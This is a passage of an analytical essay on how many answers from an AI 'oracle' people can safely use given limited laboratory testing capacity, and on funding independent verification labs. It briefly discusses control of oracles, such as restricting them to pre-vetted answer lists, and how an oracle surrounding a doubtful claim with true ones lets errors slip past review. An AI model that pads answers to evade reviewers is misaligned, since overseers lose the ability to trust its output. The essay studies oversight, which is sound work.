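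A few tests can also support a whole group of answers if they differ in a simple way. If 250 alloys contain slightly different amounts of one metal, measuring ten across the range may be enough to predict the strength of the others. That is 0.04 tests per answer, so 500 tests could cover 12,500 answers. The prediction will fail if the alloy suddenly becomes brittle between two of the measured amounts.

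Cheap screening helps in a different way. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models a system that screens many candidates roughly and verifies a few of them carefully. The share of verifications that turn out to be useful is at most about:

base rate + 0.59 × √(information from screening × number screened ÷ number verified)

Suppose 1% of 100,000 candidates are useful and the laboratory can verify 500. Random choice would find about five useful ones. A very poor screen, which reveals about a thousandth as many bits of information about each candidate as a perfect one, could raise this to at most 47. The real gain may be much smaller, because it depends on some candidates scoring far above the rest. Screening makes the 500 tests more productive, but the laboratory still tests every answer it uses, so it still cannot use more than 500.

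Some answers need more than one test. To find out whether an oracle can pick promising research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding its choice and a randomly chosen project and comparing the two, so checking one answer takes two projects. A long report may contain hundreds of separate claims to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) shows that if a reviewer can check only a fixed number of claims, a pass is weaker evidence of the report's quality as the report gets longer.

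Suppose half of all reports contain one false claim, and a reviewer checks ten claims picked at random. If a report of 20 claims passes, there is a 67% chance that it contains no error. For a report of 200 claims, the chance is only 51%, up from 50% before the review, and the reviewer would have to check 100 claims to reach 67%. So when an oracle surrounds a doubtful claim with many true ones, even with no intention to deceive, an error is more likely to pass review, and passing is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

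The argument also assumes that every mistake is unacceptable. When mistakes do little harm, testing a random sample of answers can be enough to justify using thousands of others untested.

### When an answer passes its test and still does harm

The limit of 500 can also be far too high. A compound or device that passes its test may also do things the laboratory didn't measure. John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. People later discover that they can easily turn the generator into a bomb.

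The AI in this story does not lie, and it would have described the danger if asked. The owner did not think to ask. Testing the generator's power output would not have revealed the danger either, and nobody can take back plans that are already online.

Something similar has happened without AI. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and tests confirmed both properties. In 1974, more than forty years later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Repeating the original tests more times would not have revealed this danger, because the damage happened high in the atmosphere.

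A laboratory can test for the harms it thinks of, but these tests quickly use up its capacity. If each answer needs one test of whether it works and 20 for possible side effects, a laboratory that can run 500 tests can check only 23 answers. The 20 tests may still miss an important harm that the laboratory didn't think of.

Wentworth concludes that people should not rely on users to ask the right questions about systems too complicated for them to understand, and that the AI or its designers should do more to make its answers safe. One commenter replied that no tool is completely safe and that accident rates have fallen as people have learned how accidents happen. On this view, people could keep learning this way, with help from AI, without first needing a perfectly safe system.

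The disagreement depends partly on how fast people learn from accidents. If each of 500 new designs has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. But if the chance per design halves with every hundred designs, the total risk never exceeds about 18%, however many designs people use. An 18% chance of catastrophe is still terrible, so learning from accidents makes much more sense for products like kitchen appliances, whose failures do less harm, than for designs that could cause a catastrophe.

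Another commenter called the story a problem of misuse, which people could reduce by controlling access to the AI. Controlling access would help with a generator that somebody could turn into a bomb, but it would not have helped with the refrigerants, which did their damage in ordinary use.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle offers some protection against a deliberately dangerous design. It can choose only from a list of answers that people already consider safe, so it can't invent a molecule with a hidden purpose. But answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. If people want to combine answers from several such oracles, they have to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. If a check takes a week, they can ask at most 52 linked questions a year. The time each check takes sets this limit, even if the laboratory has spare capacity.

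### A limit for each type of answer

No single number can describe how many of an oracle's answers people can safely use. The original argument holds best for answers that could do serious harm and that people can check only by experiment. Suppose the laboratory divides its 500 tests, spending 300 on a random audit of 90,000 low-risk answers and 200 on high-risk ones that need five tests each:

| Type of answer | What limits its use | In the example |
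|---|---|---|
| A computer can check it completely | Computing power, and people to confirm that it answers the intended question | It needs no laboratory tests |
| A mistake would be cheap and easy to undo | The failure rate that users will accept | If all 300 tests pass, people can use all 90,000 answers, of which up to about 900 may be wrong |
| A mistake could do serious harm | Tests available ÷ tests per answer, including tests for side effects | 200 tests allow at most 40 answers |
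| The harm would appear only after long or widespread use | How gradually people introduce it and how closely they watch for harm | Short tests can't justify rapid, widespread use |

The laboratory can therefore use far more than 500 low-risk answers but far fewer than 500 high-risk ones. A more reliable oracle would let it use more high-risk answers, because fewer tests would go to bad ones. Once nearly every answer passed, the laboratory would need more capacity or better tests to increase that number further.

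Somebody also has to decide which answers are low-risk, usually by reading them. In 1930 a sensible chemist would probably have classified the new refrigerants as low-risk. The laboratory can make such mistakes less likely by considering how widely people will use an answer and whether they can stop using it, as well as the harms it can foresee. For example, it could treat a new refrigerant as low-risk in ten test machines but not in every refrigerator in the world.

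## Independent checking capacity as a safety priority

The company that built an oracle could offer to run a customer's 500 tests for free. The customer would save a lot of money, but the results would come from a company that loses sales whenever an answer fails. A check is independent if the people running it have no stake in the answer, and if neither they nor their equipment share a source of error with the system that gave it. Few checks fully meet this standard, so a buyer has to ask in what respects a laboratory is independent.

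### The parts of independence

A laboratory's independence has five parts. Its ownership, its funding and the choice of what it tests determine whether it has a stake in the answer. Its instruments and methods, and the software that interprets its results, determine whether it could repeat the original mistake.

| Part | Developer's own laboratory | Paid contract laboratory | Public facility |
|---|---|---|---|
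| Ownership | The developer | A separate company | A government or university |
| Funding | The developer | Usually the developer, through fees | Mostly taxpayers |
| Choice of what to test | The developer | Usually the developer | Often a review panel, from proposals that scientists submit |
| Instruments and methods | The developer chooses both | Its own instruments, but the customer may specify the assay | Its own, though several facilities may share a supplier |
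| Software that interprets results | Possibly the developer's own AI | Its own, or the customer interprets the data | Its own, or a partner company's |

A developer's own laboratory is the least independent of these, but it can still be useful, because a developer that plans to build on an answer has good reason to find mistakes early. Relying on it alone is a problem because nobody outside the company knows which tests it ran or which results it left out.

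A contract laboratory is a separate business, but the customer usually picks the samples and decides which results to publish. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing an honest test. If the developer orders such tests from five laboratories and publishes only the best result, the claim has a 23% chance of appearing confirmed. The developer could prevent this by registering every test in advance. It could also pay into a fund whose managers choose the laboratory and publish all the results.

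A public facility has the most independent ownership and funding, but AI companies may still be closely involved. The Department of Energy lists OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Lila Sciences among the partners in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. If a national laboratory tested a proposal from an OpenAI model and used OpenAI's software to interpret the results, the check could repeat the model's mistake.

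Laboratories with different owners may also share equipment. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) is working on new automated laboratories at Caltech, the University of Maryland and Northwestern University, and is building another for the Department of Energy. Suppose two laboratories each misread 5% of failed samples as successes. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same two or three failed samples in every 1,000. If a shared system gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, that number rises to about 26. Nobody has measured this correlation for Ginkgo's systems, and it may be much lower. Still, a confirmation from a laboratory with different equipment is worth more.

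An independent check can expose a mistake even if it changes only one part of the original work. Without A-Lab's powders or any robots, Leeman and colleagues found serious problems by analysing its published X-ray patterns in a different way. A developer can therefore make its claims much easier to check by publishing the raw measurements, which costs very little. But a new analysis can't reveal that somebody contaminated the sample, so another laboratory has to make the material again to check for that.

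### New laboratories and their purposes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up a national network of automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. It originally offered up to $100 million and expected to make at most six awards, each worth up to $5 million a year for four years. In 2026, NSF announced that the programme had grown to $380 million for 20 teams. The average award is $19 million over four years, close to the original $20 million maximum, so the extra money mostly pays for more laboratories rather than bigger ones. Penn State, for example, received $20 million to lead a group of 21 partners.

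NSF presents the network mainly as a way to speed up discovery. But the Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding about $20 million to encourage reproducible work, shared data and rapid publication, all of which would make results easier to check.

The network is part of the Genesis Mission, which Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, describes as a $5 billion effort by several agencies. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*. It also covers AI models, supercomputers and quantum systems, so the $5 billion is a poor guide to how much testing capacity the country will get.

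One of its flagship laboratories is still under construction. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) won a four-year contract worth up to $47 million to supply Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State with an automated system that will grow microbes and measure their traits, using more than 100 connected instruments. According to EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*, the government approved the facility in the 2024 fiscal year, broke ground on October 20, 2026, and plans to admit users in the 2029 fiscal year.

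Rickey, in *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*, explains that a small prototype called AMP2 opened in December 2025. Scientific American mistakenly reported that the $47 million system opened then. According to Soufi (2025), in *Ginkgo Joins Genesis Project to Build a $47 Million Autonomous Robot Lab*, AMP2 occupies an 1,800-square-foot laboratory, handles microbes that live without oxygen, and cost about $4.6 million.

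The Department of Energy has also chosen four projects to improve laboratory robots, and two of them are largely about reliability. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) says that DART, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, will study when robots produce scientifically valid results and compile an atlas of verified failures. TRACE, led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, will develop evaluations that other laboratories can rerun. These two projects check the robots rather than the AI's proposals, but that is clearly worth doing after the A-Lab dispute.

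British programmes are smaller. Techpolitik's *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* reports that ARIA, a government agency that funds risky research, doubled its AI Scientist programme to £6 million. The money supports 12 projects, averaging £500,000 each, on systems that plan and run experiments with little human help. In late 2025, the government's Sovereign AI Unit also invited proposals for autonomous laboratories. Earlier that year, Boakye, Byrne and colleagues (2025) suggested in *A New National Purpose* that Britain's planned zones for AI data centres be extended to cover automated laboratories.

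Google DeepMind has its own wet laboratory, which handles real chemicals and cells, inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. It also gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and pays for experiments to test the system's hypotheses. The company's essay gives no spending figures for either.

| Programme | Main purpose | Value as an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| NSF network | Speed up discovery and develop automated methods | High, if outsiders can use it to test other people's claims |
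| AMP2 and its $47 million successor | Speed up discoveries about microbes | High, but only for claims about microbes |
| DART and TRACE | Make laboratory robots reliable and their results repeatable | Indirect, since they improve the laboratories that do the checks |
| ARIA's AI Scientist programme | Develop AI that plans and runs experiments | Low, and it will probably add proposals |
| UK call for autonomous laboratories | Build national research capacity | Depends on who runs the laboratories |
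| Google DeepMind's Crick laboratory | Experiments by an AI developer | Low, because the developer runs it |
| Google DeepMind's grants | Check hypotheses from its own AI | Moderate, because outside scientists do the work but the developer pays |

An AI developer funds the programme in the table that is aimed most directly at checking its AI's proposals. The public laboratories are more independent, but their main aim is speed. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since scientists looking for discoveries also test hypotheses. But they mostly choose to test their own, and the NSF and Pacific Northwest announcements do not mention reserving time to check anyone else's.

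Private companies are building more capacity. Techpolitik reports that Periodic Labs raised $300 million and Lila Sciences $235 million, together more than NSF is spending on its whole network. Both companies want laboratories mainly to make their own discoveries. Lila says it developed an experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort, but Scientific American notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

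### The safety case

Faster science would be a good enough reason to build many of these laboratories. The argument for treating independent checks as a safety priority needs several more premises:

1. People will get many answers from AI that could do serious harm if they are wrong.
2. Often only a physical check can reveal the mistake.
3. Organizations that profit from the answers will sometimes skip the check or report it selectively.
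4. Private companies will not build enough independent capacity to make up for this.
5. Laboratories take years to build, so governments should start before the need is urgent.
6. The new laboratories will test the dangerous answers, and people will act on the results.

The need for physical checks is well established for medicines and industrial chemicals but much weaker for software and mathematics. There is decent evidence that organizations sometimes cut checks under pressure, as the smear laboratories did, though nobody knows how often. The claim that facilities take years to build is the easiest to support, because the Pacific Northwest facility will take about five years from approval to its first users. The AI systems of 2029 will probably be very different from those the facility's designers had in mind in 2024.

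The argument is weakest where it assumes that the new laboratories will test dangerous answers. A panel that chooses proposals for their scientific interest may never pick a dull but important one, such as retesting a coating that a thousand factories already use. A facility could fix much of this by reserving a small share of its time. For example, a facility that ran 10,000 tests a year could use 3% of them, or 300, to check a random sample of answers from one widely used AI system. If none failed, the system's failure rate would probably be below 1%. Each high-risk answer would need more tests, for the same reasons that limit the safe use of an oracle.

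### Verification as a public good

Because other companies share the benefit of each check, Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification as a public good, something many people can use at once and whose provider cannot easily charge them all. Governments would pay for certified datasets, registries of real-world outcomes, shared tests and common audit formats. They would also subsidize independent auditors to look for faults in widely used AI systems and publish what they find.

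Catalini and colleagues expect that, without this, companies will keep their records of rare failures private because the records give them an advantage over competitors. Other companies would then repeat the same mistakes.

The argument fits test results well, though their list does not include laboratories. Suppose ten laboratories are each about to waste $10,000 on the same false hit, and a test that would expose it costs $50,000. The test would save them $100,000 in total, but no single laboratory would buy it. If a government paid for the test and published the result, the net saving would be $50,000.

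Two teams cannot use the same laboratory furnace at once, and companies can and do sell laboratory time. Ginkgo, for example, already runs a service that gives scientists a price for an experiment and carries it out remotely. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* calls testing capacity a "club good" that markets will not build. Economists normally use that term for something members can share without getting in each other's way, like a half-empty swimming pool, so it does not fit a laboratory with a long queue.

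Republic of Science makes a better argument about fixed costs. A high-end microscope can cost tens of millions of dollars, and few universities or companies would use one enough to justify buying their own. Publicly funding an instrument also carries less risk, because it can test many hypotheses and remains useful even if most of them are wrong. This supports public funding for expensive shared equipment, and the example of the ten laboratories supports public funding for publishing results. Neither argument justifies giving a company free tests if it keeps the results secret.

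### Objections to building more capacity

A laboratory that can quickly test medicines can also quickly test poisons. Scientific American reports that industry leaders and members of Congress see autonomous laboratories as a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. The Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest will allow remote operation and support work at biosafety level 2, which covers microbes that pose a moderate risk to people. Remote access lets far more scientists run tests, but staff may never meet the people who order them.

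Facilities can reduce this danger by verifying users' identities, having experts screen requests and keeping the most dangerous microbes out of automated systems. A public facility that reviews every proposal is more likely to notice a suspicious one than a private laboratory that answers only to its owner. But screening will miss some dangerous requests, and even toxicity tests, which are among the most useful safety checks, could help somebody find a more effective poison.

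Some proposals are too dangerous to test. If an AI suggests a change that might make a virus spread faster, testing it could create the faster-spreading virus. The safe response is to leave the proposal untested, so extra testing capacity doesn't help. Safety is therefore a reason to expand capacity for only some kinds of test.

More testing capacity may also attract more proposals. Republic of Science cites a finding by Boudou and McKeon that extra public computing capacity led researchers to study newer and less popular topics and to broaden their projects. If testing capacity has the same effect, the backlog may not shrink, but laboratories would still find more correct proposals.

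The extra demand would be a safety problem if organizations also used more untested answers. Suppose a company uses 1,000 answers a year and can test half of them. If its testing capacity doubles, it can test all 1,000, but if it also starts using 2,000 answers, it will act on 1,000 untested ones instead of 500. A government that funds laboratories for safety should therefore track how many untested high-risk answers people are using, because the length of the testing queue is a poor measure of that number.

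Techpolitik raises the opposite concern, that too few outsiders will want to use a shared laboratory. Cloud computing succeeded because almost every business needs a server, but most businesses do not run experiments. Both problems could occur at once, with long queues for a few popular instruments while others stand idle. Funding laboratories in stages would let governments see which tests people request before paying for more.

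The money might also do more good elsewhere. The US government is reportedly diverting research funds to Genesis, although Darío Gil, who leads the programme, disputed this in Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). If the money for robots came out of scientists' grants, the country could end up with more machines and fewer people able to interpret their results. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* accepts the programme's basic aim but recommends choosing fewer than 26 priority areas and clarifying what its platform is for.

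Money may be better spent on improving tests than on running more of them. Brad Ringeisen of the Innovative Genomics Institute told Scientific American that scientists could either run many more experiments with the same failure rate or build more precise models of disease, and his institute has chosen the second. Scannell and Bosley's work on predictive validity also supports improving the models. A new laboratory can help by spending some of its time finding out which cheap tests agree with expensive ones.

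The sums are also small compared with the cost of checking everything. NSF's network will receive about $95 million a year. The Assay Guidance Manual estimates that confirming one drug project's hits costs $522,000, so the network could cover about 180 projects a year if it did nothing else. No plausible budget will cover testing every AI proposal, so the choice of tests matters at least as much as the number of laboratories. Physical checks protect people only from wrong or harmful answers. They would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer system, so they should not replace other safety research.

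Even with enough money, scientists may not want to do the checking. Journals and universities mostly reward new findings, so a young researcher who spends a year confirming somebody else's material may get little credit for it. Techpolitik says that failed experiments rarely make it into papers, though AI models need to learn from them, and that nobody has much incentive to make different laboratories' equipment and data compatible.

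A public laboratory could pay staff to repeat experiments and judge them on accuracy. Like the hospital technicians who run blood tests, they would not be expected to publish discoveries. The laboratory could publish every result automatically, including failures, which fits Astera's plans for the NSF network. Automation should also make repeating experiments less tedious. Universities would still reward the same work as before, but the laboratory could operate without their approval.

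### Reducing the demand for tests

Governments and laboratories can also reduce how many tests people ask for. This is usually much faster than putting up a building, but each method discourages some useful tests along with the wasteful ones.

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the AI for fewer, better-supported answers | Costs almost nothing | Leaves out correct answers that the AI ranks low |
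| Ration tests through a review panel | Poor laboratories can take part | Panels may favour interesting proposals over risky ones |
| Charge for each test | Discourages weak proposals | Discourages people from checking somebody else's claim |
| Make proposers fund tests of a sample | Makes flooding laboratories expensive | May discourage companies from publishing their proposals |
| Make organizations liable for untested claims | Concentrates on answers that could do harm | Works poorly when harm is delayed or the company is small |

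The easiest change is to request fewer proposals. If the AI in the earlier example listed only its 500 best proposals instead of all 5,750 that passed the filter, the laboratory could test the whole list and would find 200 correct ones, but it would miss the other 600 correct ones. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, wants models to have "epistemic humility", meaning that they recognise and admit what they don't know. He warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, so a short answer with evidence for each claim is also easier to review.

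But an AI that gives only well-supported answers may become too conservative. Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents tuned for caution can drift towards safe, familiar ideas, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. A short list also doesn't show that the AI chose well. The laboratory should occasionally test a few proposals that the AI left out.

Public facilities already ration access. The new Pacific Northwest laboratory will choose among competing proposals. Stiffler (2026) reports in *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* that scientists will not have to pay. The laboratory's prototype serves only Genesis projects through 2026 and opens to the wider research community in 2027, according to Tri-Cities Business News. Free access is fair to poorer laboratories, but it gives applicants no reason to hold back weak proposals, and AI makes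 applications easy to write. A facility could limit how many applications each scientist submits, as the National Institutes of Health has done for grants, or hold a lottery among applications that meet a basic standard.

Charging for tests makes applicants consider how likely a proposal is to work. Suppose a correct proposal is worth $10,000 to the laboratory that submits it. If 14% of the laboratory's proposals are correct, an average test is worth $1,400. If a better filter raises the share to 45%, an average test is worth $4,500. A $2,000 fee would therefore discourage the laboratory from submitting proposals unless it used the better filter. But the same fee would discourage a university chemist who suspects that a company's published claim is wrong and has nothing to gain from proving it. A facility could charge people who test their own proposals and waive the fee for those who check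 other people's.

Proposers could instead pay for a random audit. If an AI company sells 100,000 answers and each test costs $1,000, testing them all would cost $100 million, but testing a random 300 would cost $300,000, or $3 for each answer sold. The company should not choose the laboratory, the sample, or which results to publish. The requirement to pay should apply only to answers that a company sells or uses. If Google DeepMind had owed a fee for each of GNoME's 380,000 predicted crystals, it might have kept the list private, and outside chemists could not have found its problems.

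Liability would have the largest effect on answers that could do serious harm. Catalini and colleagues propose that companies using highly autonomous AI should have to carry insurance or set aside capital in proportion to the harm they could cause. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the worst risks. To price this insurance, insurers would also need standard accident reports and reliable records of what each system did. Companies could earn some legal protection by submitting to independent audits, which would give them a reason to pay for good ones.

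Unlike the other methods, liability is likely to increase demand for tests. The company with the new catalyst skipped its test when customers bore most of the loss, but bought the test when it had to pay for the loss in full. If thousands of companies started buying tests at once, they would all need laboratories. A government that plans to introduce this kind of liability should start building laboratory capacity several years earlier. Otherwise, companies will have to choose between waiting longer and buying quick, poor tests to satisfy their insurers.
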